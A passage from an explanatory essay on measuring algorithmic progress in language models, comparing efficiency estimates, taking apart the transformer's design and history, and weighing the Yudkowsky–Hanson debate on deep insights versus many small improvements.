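Fitting a formula to many models avoids that problem but has another. Ho's formula treats all laboratories as having equally good methods on any given date. In reality some have better methods, and each laboratory decides how much text and compute to use after seeing how well its methods work.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that if the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes some of the effect of their skill to the data and underestimates progress in methods. If a laboratory with excellent methods uses less data because it is already ahead, the formula overestimates progress. In simulations where true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% or 93%, depending on how skill and data use were correlated.

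Whitfill also had a clue that Ho's fit overestimates progress. In controlled experiments, which hold the method fixed, the exponent that links loss to the amount of data is about 0.37. Ho's fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast.

Whitfill called this a first-pass argument, and the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. The full correction is also too large. A rate nine times lower would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to its ninth root, about threefold, but experiments find a larger gain from the transformer alone, even in very small models. Still, Ho now calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

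### Several estimates of the yearly rate

Other studies also put progress at several-fold a year. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They separated the effect of compute from the effects of the release date and the developer. Methods that spread through the whole field made compute 7.5 times more effective between the first part of the period and the last, a gain of about 3.4-fold a year.

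Over the same period, compute at the top of their ranking rose about 5,000-fold. That probably overstates the growth, because they start from Meta's Llama 2, which came out after GPT-4, a much larger model. They concluded that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates, one of which uses prices instead of training compute. That estimate tracks the cost of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Excluding gains from better hardware, the cost fell 3.2-fold a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that algorithmic progress cut the time to train a model to GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives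 a range of two- to sixfold a year, close to the confidence interval of Ho and colleagues.

| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, up to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Test scores, 2022 to 2025 | about 3.4-fold | none stated per year |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Cost of running models | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
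| Cunningham and colleagues | Time to reach GPT-2's loss, 2019 to 2026 | about 2.5-fold | none stated |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI | All training, including the later stages | 10-fold (best guess) | 2 to 50 |

The agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them come from models that laboratories chose to build and release, and Whitfill's objection applies to those too. The uncertainty in the studies Ho reviewed spans 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found very wide ranges when it estimated progress from individual models, and had too little data to tell whether progress depended on scale.

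Ho found his own best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain per year suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so at that rate the later model should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He thought this could be because better training data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress, and because a few scale-dependent ideas became more valuable as training runs grew.

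### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about 50,000 times smaller than GPT-3. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, often an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

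The largest single gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it. A better rule for updating the parameters gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of representing each word's position in the text gave 1.44-fold. Changing the function that each unit applies to its input gave 1.17-fold. Different schedules for the size of the training steps made less than a 5% difference.

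Multiplying separately measured improvements overstates progress. The individual gains from changes made since the first transformers multiply to 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues undid these changes together, they lost a factor of only 1.33. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. The researchers compared this to putting the engine of a Ford Model T, an early mass-produced car, into a modern car, where it would run worse than in the original because the other parts do not suit it.

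The total from the experiments came to about 76, even after adding generous allowances from other papers for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and mixture of experts (a design that runs only part of the network for each token). The estimate of 22,000 is 290 times as large.

The team compared extremely weak models, at a loss of 5.3, which means that a model typically gave the right next token a probability of about half a percent. A method that matters only in a good model would not show up in such a test.

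### What happens when the models grow

Gundlach and colleagues then trained a series of LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. All the models learned from the same kind of web text, and the team tuned the step size separately for each design. They fitted a power law to the avoidable loss of each series:

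| Design | Exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with the components of 2017 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

The big change in slope came with the transformer. All the team's later changes to it together moved the exponent by only 0.004. The exponents are lower than the roughly 0.15 implied by Hoffmann's Chinchilla measurements, but those used different text, split into tokens differently. Another group using the same tokens as Gundlach's team found 0.092 to 0.106 for transformers.

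The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolated to 2017 levels of compute, it is about 77-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at only 7.2-fold, with nearly the same figure for very different amounts of compute. The estimates differ partly because their formula gives every transformer the same percentage reduction in avoidable loss, so it cannot represent an advantage that grows with scale.

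### The arithmetic of 3,360

To compare their results with 22,000, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as the compute of a notable model in 2023. In the latest version of the paper, the total gain over an LSTM at that scale is 3,360-fold, made up of three factors:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer that follows the Kaplan recipe for dividing compute between model size and text
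- 3.7 from the Chinchilla correction to that recipe
- 2.6 from everything else

The product is about 3,390, which matches the published total apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, the change of architecture accounts for 72% of the total, the Chinchilla correction for 16% and the remainder for 12%. The remainder, a factor of 2.6, includes a doubling for mixture of experts that the team took from other papers, so the other refinements contribute a factor of only about 1.3. The team calculated the Chinchilla factor of 3.7 from a formula rather than measuring it in training runs. The formula assumes that Hoffmann's scaling law is correct and calculates how much compute the Kaplan recipe wastes. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, it does give 3.7.

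The larger factor depends on whether the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the transformer's compute or the LSTM's. If an early transformer uses that much, the fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much to match it, which is close to 352 × 3.7. If the LSTM uses that much, a transformer could match it with about 230 times less. Both results are correct, but they differ sixfold because the gain changes with scale.

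The total also depends on other choices. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gave 6,930. In their latest version, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860 when the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents is made 25% smaller or larger and the curves are fixed at the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. In every case they tried, the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain, so their conclusion about where the progress came from is firmer than their estimate of the total.

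Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the remaining 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000 could come from better data, errors in the exponents, or many small ideas they did not test. The two totals also cover slightly different years, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the 22,000 as progress since 2012, while Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014.

### Progress measured against what

Scale dependence also makes it unclear what a yearly rate of progress means. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same kind of modern mixture-of-experts transformer every year with exponentially growing compute. The model's efficiency relative to an LSTM improves by about 63% a year, because its advantage grows with compute. But it is always twice as efficient as a transformer without mixture of experts, so its rate of improvement over that baseline is zero.

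The developer in this example has discovered nothing since the first year, yet a researcher who compared each new model with the LSTM would record rapid algorithmic progress and might forecast more. By the same measure, that forecast could come true even if developers never improved on today's methods. A figure such as "threefold a year" therefore needs a named method for comparison and a stated amount of compute.

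The same effect makes it hard to separate the contributions of compute and ideas. A developer who changes only the architecture or only the budget misses part of the gain from changing both. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the steady growth in measured efficiency may mostly reflect the steady growth in spending.

### Reasons for caution

The weakest point of the experiments is how far their results have to be extrapolated. In his review, Ho notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusions about 2023 depend on extending the curves by five orders of magnitude. He understood from Gundlach that the team had little compute. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips that were already several years old.

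The slopes may change at larger scales. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap, but nobody has tested this at a large enough scale to matter, partly because tuning a large LSTM would be expensive.

The team did no experiments on training data. They covered only methods known by 2023, which left out most of the later work on reinforcement learning and on reasoning models, which generate a long chain of steps before answering. They cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, though such models cost more to run. Their own figures measure the efficiency of pretraining, which is only one part of what makes a model useful.

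The 700-fold fall in training time reported by Cunningham and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with those results. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of the improvement can come from replacing the LSTM. The target loss stayed the same, so the fall is evidence of much progress that did not require ever larger runs. Some of it may come from software that keeps the chips busier, since the measure is time and not the number of operations, and some probably comes from better data.

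Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago (2025) took a middle position in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, dividing innovations into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly in large runs. Their second group includes the transformer, mixture of experts and sparse attention, which relates each token to only some of the others. From the results in the original transformer paper, they calculated that the transformer needed 20 to 50 times less compute than earlier translation systems of similar quality.

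They also trained small models of two sizes. The methods that should help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent methods did worse than the baseline in the smaller models and matched it in the larger ones. This supports the distinction, although matching the baseline is far from showing a large gain. Sanderson and colleagues concluded that limits on hardware would slow progress but not stop it. Gundlach's results suggest that such limits would slow it more than Sanderson's group thought.

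### What scale dependence means for the original dispute

If the extrapolation is roughly right, a single change of architecture supplied most of the measured improvement in pretraining up to 2023, and most other changes contributed less than a factor of 1.5 each. This is closer to Yudkowsky's few big insights than to Hanson's many small ones. But the gain from the new architecture was small at first and became enormous only because developers kept spending more on computing power. A small team with the right idea but not much computing power would have gained little from it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that total algorithmic progress for someone limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that ten years of Moore's law would bring.

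Small experiments can also overstate an innovation's value. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining at OpenAI, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

In August 2026, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which argues that the gains from mixture of experts also grow with scale. It cites two studies that put the gains at 7-fold and 20-fold instead of 2-fold. If the gains do grow with scale, Gundlach and colleagues understated its role. However, the two estimates differ widely, and the larger one is at the lower compute.

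More compute should also make scale-dependent ideas easier to find. According to the notes, if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly that somebody would soon notice. Lasting secrets are therefore less likely, because any rival with a large computer has a good chance of stumbling on an idea that gives a huge advantage at large scale. This assumes that rivals try the idea at all, which is less certain if it looks poor in the small experiments that people usually run first.

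Forethought also applied the argument to proposals for slowing AI down. A legal limit on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than people have assumed, because many better methods would have less effect below the limit. Governments would then have less need to restrict research on algorithms. If they let runs keep growing, they would be unlikely to hold back algorithmic progress, because researchers would keep finding new methods through the larger runs.

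The evidence on self-improving AI is less clear. Yudkowsky expected a machine to improve its own design without needing much more hardware. If past gains depended on growing compute, a machine with fixed compute has less to gain from working on its own design, and Ho now considers a rapid intelligence explosion less likely than he did. Forethought points out that the same dependence could support the opposite conclusion, because today's runs may have opened up possibilities that earlier researchers, with less compute, could not see.

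Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, for the feedback to sustain itself, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, with compute and staff held constant. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%, and rising. In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, that corresponds to a k of about 0.6. The calculation depends on an estimate of how fast algorithms have improved in response to research effort. If larger budgets produced some of that improvement, research was less effective than the estimate implies, and k is lower.

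## Whether the transformer was a deep insight

Most of the gain in training efficiency that experimenters can trace to particular methods comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, so the case for deep insights in recent AI depends heavily on whether the transformer was one. Eight researchers working at Google published the design in June 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. Their paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017), reported that a network could beat the best existing translation systems without reading a sentence one word at a time.

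### How the design works

A transformer first turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, 512 numbers long in the smaller of the 2017 models, and training adjusts these numbers along with the other parameters. "Bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about money until later layers mix in information from surrounding words.

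The network does this mixing by attention. It multiplies the vector at each position by three tables of learned numbers, which gives three new vectors called the query, the key and the value. To find out how relevant one word is to another, it compares the query of the second with the key of the first. The value is what the relevant word contributes. The whole calculation fits on one line:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

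Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the positions, one per row, and d is the length of a key. QKᵀ is a table of scores, one for each pair of query and key. Each score is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. Softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

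In the sentence "Mary hurt herself", the network needs to connect "herself" to "Mary". In this invented example, each key has four numbers, so √d is 2, and the query for "herself" is (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (4, 0) |
| hurt | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 4) |
| herself | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

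The powers of e are 7.39, 1 and 2.72. They add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. The result for "herself" is

0.67 × (4, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 4) + 0.24 × (1, 1) ≈ (2.9, 0.6)

which is mostly the value of "Mary". The network does the same for the other two words with their own queries. Nobody enters a rule about pronouns. The tables that produce the queries and keys start out random, and training changes them because good links between words improve the predictions. When Vaswani's team inspected their trained network, they found parts of it that seemed to link "its" to the noun it stood for.

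Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If the numbers in a query and a key are random, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the dot product of 64 pairs has a variance of 64, so it is typically about 8 away from zero. A word whose score is 8 higher than another's gets about 3,000 times the weight. Nearly all the weight then falls on one word, and small changes to the parameters hardly alter the result, so the gradients used in training are close to zero. Dividing by √64, or 8, reduces the typical size of a score to about 1.

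Each layer of the 2017 model made eight such comparisons, called heads, in parallel. Each head had its own tables, so one could link pronouns to names while another linked verbs to their objects.

After attention, a feed-forward layer processes the vector at each position separately. It expands the vector's 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative numbers to zero and combines the rest into 512 new numbers. This step moves no information between words, but it has most of the parameters in a typical layer. In the half of the 2017 model that read the source sentence, each layer had about 2.1 million parameters for this step and 1.05 million for attention.

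Two other devices make it practical to stack many layers. A residual connection adds the input of each step to its output, so that a layer has to learn only a correction to what it receives. Layer normalisation rescales the vector so that its numbers neither explode nor vanish on the way up. Together they make each step

output = normalise(x + step(x))

where the step is either attention or the feed-forward layer. The smaller 2017 model had six layers for reading the source sentence and six for writing the translation, and most chatbots today use only the writing half. The last vector in the stack gives a probability for every possible next token.

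Attention doesn't depend on word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same vectors. Vaswani and colleagues solved this by adding to each token's vector a pattern of numbers that depends on the token's position.

### Training on every position at once

An LSTM keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at each word:

summary at word t = f(word t, summary at word t − 1)

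A recurrent network cannot compute its summary at word 1,000 until it has computed the 999 before it, and adding chips does not shorten the wait. Developers can process many texts in parallel, but if the texts are long, the chips soon run out of memory.

A transformer has no such chain. The training text is already complete, so the network can predict the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on, all at the same time. To stop it from using the tokens it has to predict, the program sets the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. Most of the work is large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do efficiently. When a transformer writes text, it still has to produce one token at a time, because each new token depends on the previous ones.

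Attention also shortens the path between distant words. In an LSTM, information from the first word of a long text has to survive hundreds of updates to reach the last word, while attention connects the two directly.

The drawback of attention is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. For n words and vectors of length d, attention needs roughly n²d operations per layer, while a recurrent network such as the LSTM needs roughly nd². With 50 words and vectors of 512 numbers, that is 1.3 million for attention and 13 million for the recurrent network. With 10,000 words, attention needs about twenty times as many operations as the recurrent network. Most later attempts to replace attention try to avoid this quadratic growth.

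### Where the parts came from

Attention was almost three years old when the transformer appeared. Early neural translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and wrote the translation from it, and they did badly on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) described a network that kept a separate vector for each source word and calculated a softmax-weighted average of these vectors for each word of the translation. The network learned, for example, to reverse the word order when translating "European Economic Area" into French.

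This change was already a big improvement. On BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches human ones, the same kind of network scored 17.8 without attention and 26.8 with it. But Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to recurrent networks, which still read and wrote the text one word at a time.

Residual connections came from image recognition, where Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft used them in 2015 to train networks of more than a hundred layers. Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton published layer normalisation in 2016.

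In the same year, a Google team built a small attention model with no recurrent network to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016, *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*). The model matched the words of the two sentences using dot products and a softmax, compared each matched pair separately, and added up the results. It equalled the best earlier system, at 86.3% accuracy, with 382,000 parameters instead of 3.4 million. An optional step that let the words of a sentence attend to one another raised the accuracy to 86.8%. Parikh and colleagues emphasised that the model was easy to run in parallel.

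Their model had only one round of matching and almost no sense of word order. Given a sentence in which horses pull a carriage and a dog rides in it, the model wrongly classified as true the claim that the horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog. One member of the team, Jakob Uszkoreit, later proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention generally, which led to the transformer.

A much older relative dates from 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber described one network that rapidly rewrites the parameters of another. The connection becomes clear if one leaves out the softmax. The result of attention for a query q is then

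(q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …) q

The part in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so a network can store it as a single table and add one term, vkᵀ, for each new word. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, traces this way of updating a table to his papers of 1991 and 1992. The 1991 method and this kind of simplified attention are mathematically equivalent, as he and his co-authors state in *Neural Differential Equations for Learning to Program Neural Nets* (2022). But the equivalence doesn't cover the transformer of 2017, which kept the softmax, and the early version didn't lead to anything like today's language models in the 26 years that followed.

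The transformer does poorly on a strict test of novelty. The paper's own additions were the division by √d, the use of several heads and the pattern for word positions. The last of these hardly mattered, since letting the network learn its own position vectors worked about as well. The new claim was that a deep stack of these parts could work without recurrence. In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, two reviewers disagreed about its novelty. One called the design entirely novel, while the other wrote that none of the techniques was "strikingly novel" but that combining them and getting the details to work was a major achievement.

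The paper's note on who did what supports the second reviewer, because it describes one central idea and a great deal of trial and error. It credits Uszkoreit with the proposal, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin with the first working models, and Noam Shazeer with the three additions. It also credits Niki Parmar with testing "countless model variants" and two others with long days of programming that greatly improved the results.

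### The size of the gain

The first measurements show both how large the advantage was and how much it varied. For English to German, the paper reported the following scores, with compute that the team estimated from training time and the number and speed of the chips:

| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single model | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Best earlier group of models combined | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
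| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On English-to-German translation, the smaller transformer trained in twelve hours on eight chips and beat the best ensemble of earlier models with less than a twentieth of the compute. On English to French, which had eight times as many training sentences, it scored 38.1 and lost to every earlier system in the comparison, the weakest of which scored 39.2. The larger transformer scored 41.8 according to the paper's summary, or 41.0 according to its main text. The best earlier ensemble scored 41.3 and used about fifty times as much compute. The transformer had an advantage over earlier models, but it depended on matching the model's size to the amount of data.

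Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 levels of compute. If training methods normally improve about threefold a year, that gain equals roughly four years of progress. This comparison slightly understates how exceptional the gain was, because some estimates of the normal rate already include the transformer. Judged by size, the transformer passes the test of a deep insight more clearly than any other single recorded change in language modelling.

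Removing parts one at a time gives a misleading picture of what mattered. The smaller model scored 25.8 on newstest2013, a standard set of English–German sentences that the team used to compare versions of its design. It scored 24.9 with one head instead of eight, and 24.6 without dropout, the technique against overfitting that AlexNet had used in 2012. By this measure dropout mattered more than multiple heads, one of the paper's new ideas. But every version kept attention, so the comparison could not measure the contribution of the paper's main idea.

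### Breadth

The transformer also does very well on breadth. Vaswani's team tried it on a second task, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences, with only about 40,000 training examples and few changes to the settings. It scored 91.3 out of 100, better than most specialised programs but slightly below the best, which scored 91.7. The paper ended with plans to apply the design to images, audio and video.

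Researchers soon applied the transformer, or its attention mechanism, beyond text. In 2020 a Google team cut photographs into small squares and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on the roughly one million images of the ImageNet contest, but better when trained on 300 million. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than earlier programs, used attention between the amino acids in the protein chain. In speech recognition, Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol that found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs.

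Few ideas in computing have helped with as many kinds of problem as the transformer, and that breadth is close to Yudkowsky's definition of an insight. The image results suggest why nobody had found this out sooner. A design with few built-in assumptions about its data needs more examples than one like the convolutional network, which assumes that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in a picture. The transformer therefore needed more data and compute, and in a field with little of either it might have looked like a poor choice.

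### Rivals and foresight

The transformer was one of several models from around 2017 that dropped recurrence in order to process every position at once. ByteNet, the Extended Neural GPU and ConvS2S used convolutions instead. The version of ConvS2S that Gehring and colleagues published in May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, translated English to German about as well as the recurrent systems of the day. In these convolutional models, the number of steps needed to relate two words grew with the distance between them, while in the transformer it stayed constant.

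Others shared the general aim of getting rid of step-by-step reading, and somebody would probably have achieved it within a year or two without the Google team. It is harder to judge whether they would have done it with attention alone. The parts were public, and so was Parikh's model, which was a step in that direction. If a deep insight is one that rivals would not soon have reached, the aim does not qualify, and it is uncertain whether the specific design does.

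People quickly recognised the paper's importance for language. The reviewer who doubted that the parts were novel wrote that the work was "already the talk of the community" and that many people were trying to reproduce the results. The same reviewer expected it to affect language processing almost immediately. A third reviewer wrote a short, favourable review and asked for more detail. None of the three mentioned uses beyond language.

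The inventors recall having wider ambitions. According to NVIDIA's account of a 2024 event with seven of them, Aidan Gomez said that the aim of handling every type of data was present "on day zero", and the general name "transformer" reflected it. The paper's stated plans for images, audio and video support his account. Llion Jones recalled that the team had started to remove parts of an earlier model to see how much worse it would get, and that the paper's title came from their surprise when it improved instead.

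How the transformer was developed matters for Yudkowsky's contrast between understanding and alchemy. The team reasoned clearly about parallel computing and the distance between words. But they were surprised to find in experiments that attention could work alone, they wrote that they only "suspect" why large scores harm training, and Jones describes an experiment whose outcome they had not predicted.

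The transformer's inventors also didn't regard the design as final. According to VentureBeat's *Attention is All You Need creators look beyond Transformers at Nvidia GTC*, Gomez had thought since the day after submitting the paper that it would be "really sad" if transformers were the best anyone could do. The transformer's success was only partly foreseen. Its value for language was obvious almost at once, and its inventors hoped for more, but there is no sign that anyone in 2017 expected what a version with tens of thousands of times more compute would do.

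### A short description and a long recipe

The transformer's design easily passes the test of brevity. The attention formula and the equation for each step describe most of it, and a programmer can write the whole network in a page or two of code.

The transformer was hard to train. The enthusiastic reviewer rebuilt the system and had trouble with settings that were in the code but missing from the paper. The schedule for the size of the training steps mattered a great deal. The team raised the step size steadily for the first 4,000 steps and then reduced it slowly. The simple updating rule that had worked for LSTMs failed for the reviewer, and Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with that rule on batches of more than 128 examples. The one-line formula explained the idea, but using it required these further details. They were of the small, practical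 kind that Hanson thought made up most of progress, and others could copy them because the team published its code.

### Designs that compete with it

If other architectures do as well as the transformer with the same compute, its success may come from something they share. In 2022 Gwern suggested in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the choice of architecture "all washes out at scale", because plain feed-forward and convolutional networks were catching up. He also thought that years of automated searches for better architectures had wasted compute that could have gone into enlarging a standard model. In a later note he reported that the designs without attention had remained "distinctly inferior" and that nobody used them in practice, although attention had become sparser.

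More recent alternatives are designed to reduce the computation needed to compare every word with every other. Linear attention uses the single running table from the derivation above, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But the table has limited capacity. With keys of 64 numbers, at most 64 keys can be entirely distinct from one another, and beyond that the stored items begin to blur together. Full attention keeps every key and value, so it can retrieve an exact detail from far back in the text.

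State-space models, such as Mamba (2023), also keep a summary of fixed size. Their trick is a rule that is linear in the old summary. Two successive updates, h → a₁h + b₁ and then h → a₂h + b₂, combine into one:

h → (a₂a₁)h + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

A computer can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 steps take about ten rounds instead of 1,024. The network keeps a running summary, as an LSTM does, but still trains in parallel.

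Large developers tried such designs in 2025, with conflicting results. MiniMax, a Chinese company, released a very large model in January with linear attention in seven of every eight layers. In October it returned to full attention for its next main model, M2. It said that linear attention had matched full attention on common tests but had fallen behind on multi-step reasoning problems, and that its software was less mature. The same month Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reported that a hybrid with linear attention in three of every four layers matched or beat full attention under the same training recipe. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September, used the same proportion. These are the companies' own accounts, and Moonshot ran its comparison on a model far smaller than the largest ones.

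All three hybrids kept some layers of full attention, which suggests that it does something that methods needing less computation cannot yet replace, but also that a model needs much less of it than the 2017 design used. More importantly, every serious competitor can train on all positions of a text at once. Nearly everyone has given up the LSTM's rule that each step must wait for the one before.

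However, these rivals are not independent evidence of what would have happened without the transformer, because they came years later and their builders kept much of the rest of its design, including the residual connections, and drew on years of experience in training large networks. Older comparisons disagree about whether architecture matters much for scaling. Gundlach and colleagues cite studies from 2017 and 2022 that found little difference in the exponents between architectures, and the speech study, which found a clear difference. At the NVIDIA event, Shazeer compared recurrent networks to steam engines and transformers to internal combustion. He said the industrial revolution could have happened on steam alone, but it would have been "a pain".

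### Two readings of the same design

On one reading, the transformer is the best example of a deep insight on record. This single change of architecture brought most of the gain in training efficiency that Gundlach's team reconstructed. It can be described on a page, and it works for language, images, speech and proteins. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's definition has little reason to deny that the transformer was a deep insight just because its parts were old. Calculus had precursors too. The claim that recurrence was unnecessary was new, and it surprised the people who tested it.

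On the other reading, a team unusually skilled at making such systems run assembled the transformer from parts that other people had published between 2014 and 2016. This closely matches what Hanson reported from older researchers, that new architectures are almost always rearrangements of old ones. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also depended on very large training runs. The insight would then be the general recipe of finding a network simple enough to train in parallel and giving it an enormous amount of text. Several groups were close to that recipe in 2017, and attention was the first version of it to work really well.

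The success of the hybrids makes the second reading more plausible than it was in 2022, and MiniMax's return to full attention counts against it. A direct test would train an LSTM, a state-space model and a transformer with equal care and the same large budget. The LSTM would have to run step by step on chips that do best with parallel work, and few developers have a commercial reason to pay for that.

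## What many small improvements add up to

Almost every leading language model since 2018 has been a transformer, so the methods developers have added since then are a test of Hanson's claim that most progress comes from many small advances.

In February 2026, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tried to estimate the combined effect of these methods in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He wrote the post quickly and said he had "no LLM training experience whatsoever". He relied on experiments by Gundlach's team and on readers who knew the engineering better, and he raised his main estimate from 3–5x to 10x after those readers objected. His breakdown separates kinds of improvement that other estimates mix together, but most of its numbers are guesses.

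### Five kinds of improvement

The tenfold estimate covers changes to the core learning method, such as the network's layout and the rule for updating its parameters. It equals about 30% a year since 2018 and excludes the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Byrnes allowed a factor of two or three for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for five changes that Gundlach's team had examined, and another factor of two for everything the team had left out.

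In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts. A small router scores them for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 such experts and uses eight of them for each token, plus one more that handles every token. Each token passes through 9 of the 257 experts, or 3.5%, so the model can hold far more parameters than it uses for any one token. The idea is easy to state, but it needs many adjustments. For example, if the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little, so DeepSeek's engineers correct the scores during training to keep the load even. Byrnes raised his figure from two to three because of refinements like this one.

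Methods for long texts are a separate category. While a transformer writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and with a long text this store becomes too large for the chips to handle efficiently. A design from 2019 lets all the heads share one set of keys and values. With 32 heads, this shrinks the store to a thirty-second of its size, but the model's predictions get worse. Later designs avoid most of this loss by sharing within small groups of heads or by storing a compressed copy. Byrnes thinks these methods are probably very important, but could not quantify their effect.

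FlashAttention is an example of optimisation for particular hardware. For a text of 8,000 tokens, each attention head produces a table of 64 million scores. The ordinary method writes the table to the chip's main memory and reads it back, while the arithmetic units sit idle. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit into a much smaller and faster memory beside the arithmetic units. It keeps running totals, so it can compute the same softmax without ever storing the whole table. It performs at least as many operations, so it shows no gain when measured in FLOP, but some training runs finished in a third of the time.

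Such gains have a ceiling, because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time. Byrnes guesses that optimisation could make a careless first version 20 times faster, and that many months later it could still bring perhaps a threefold gain. Then new chips and larger clusters create new bottlenecks, and engineers have to start again. According to figures collected by a commenter on the post, a training run on a single chip in 2019 reached 30% of the chip's peak speed, Google's PaLM reached 46% in 2022, and Meta's Llama 4 reached 39% in 2025. The later figures would have been much lower without years of skilled work, but that work did not compound the way a better learning method can.

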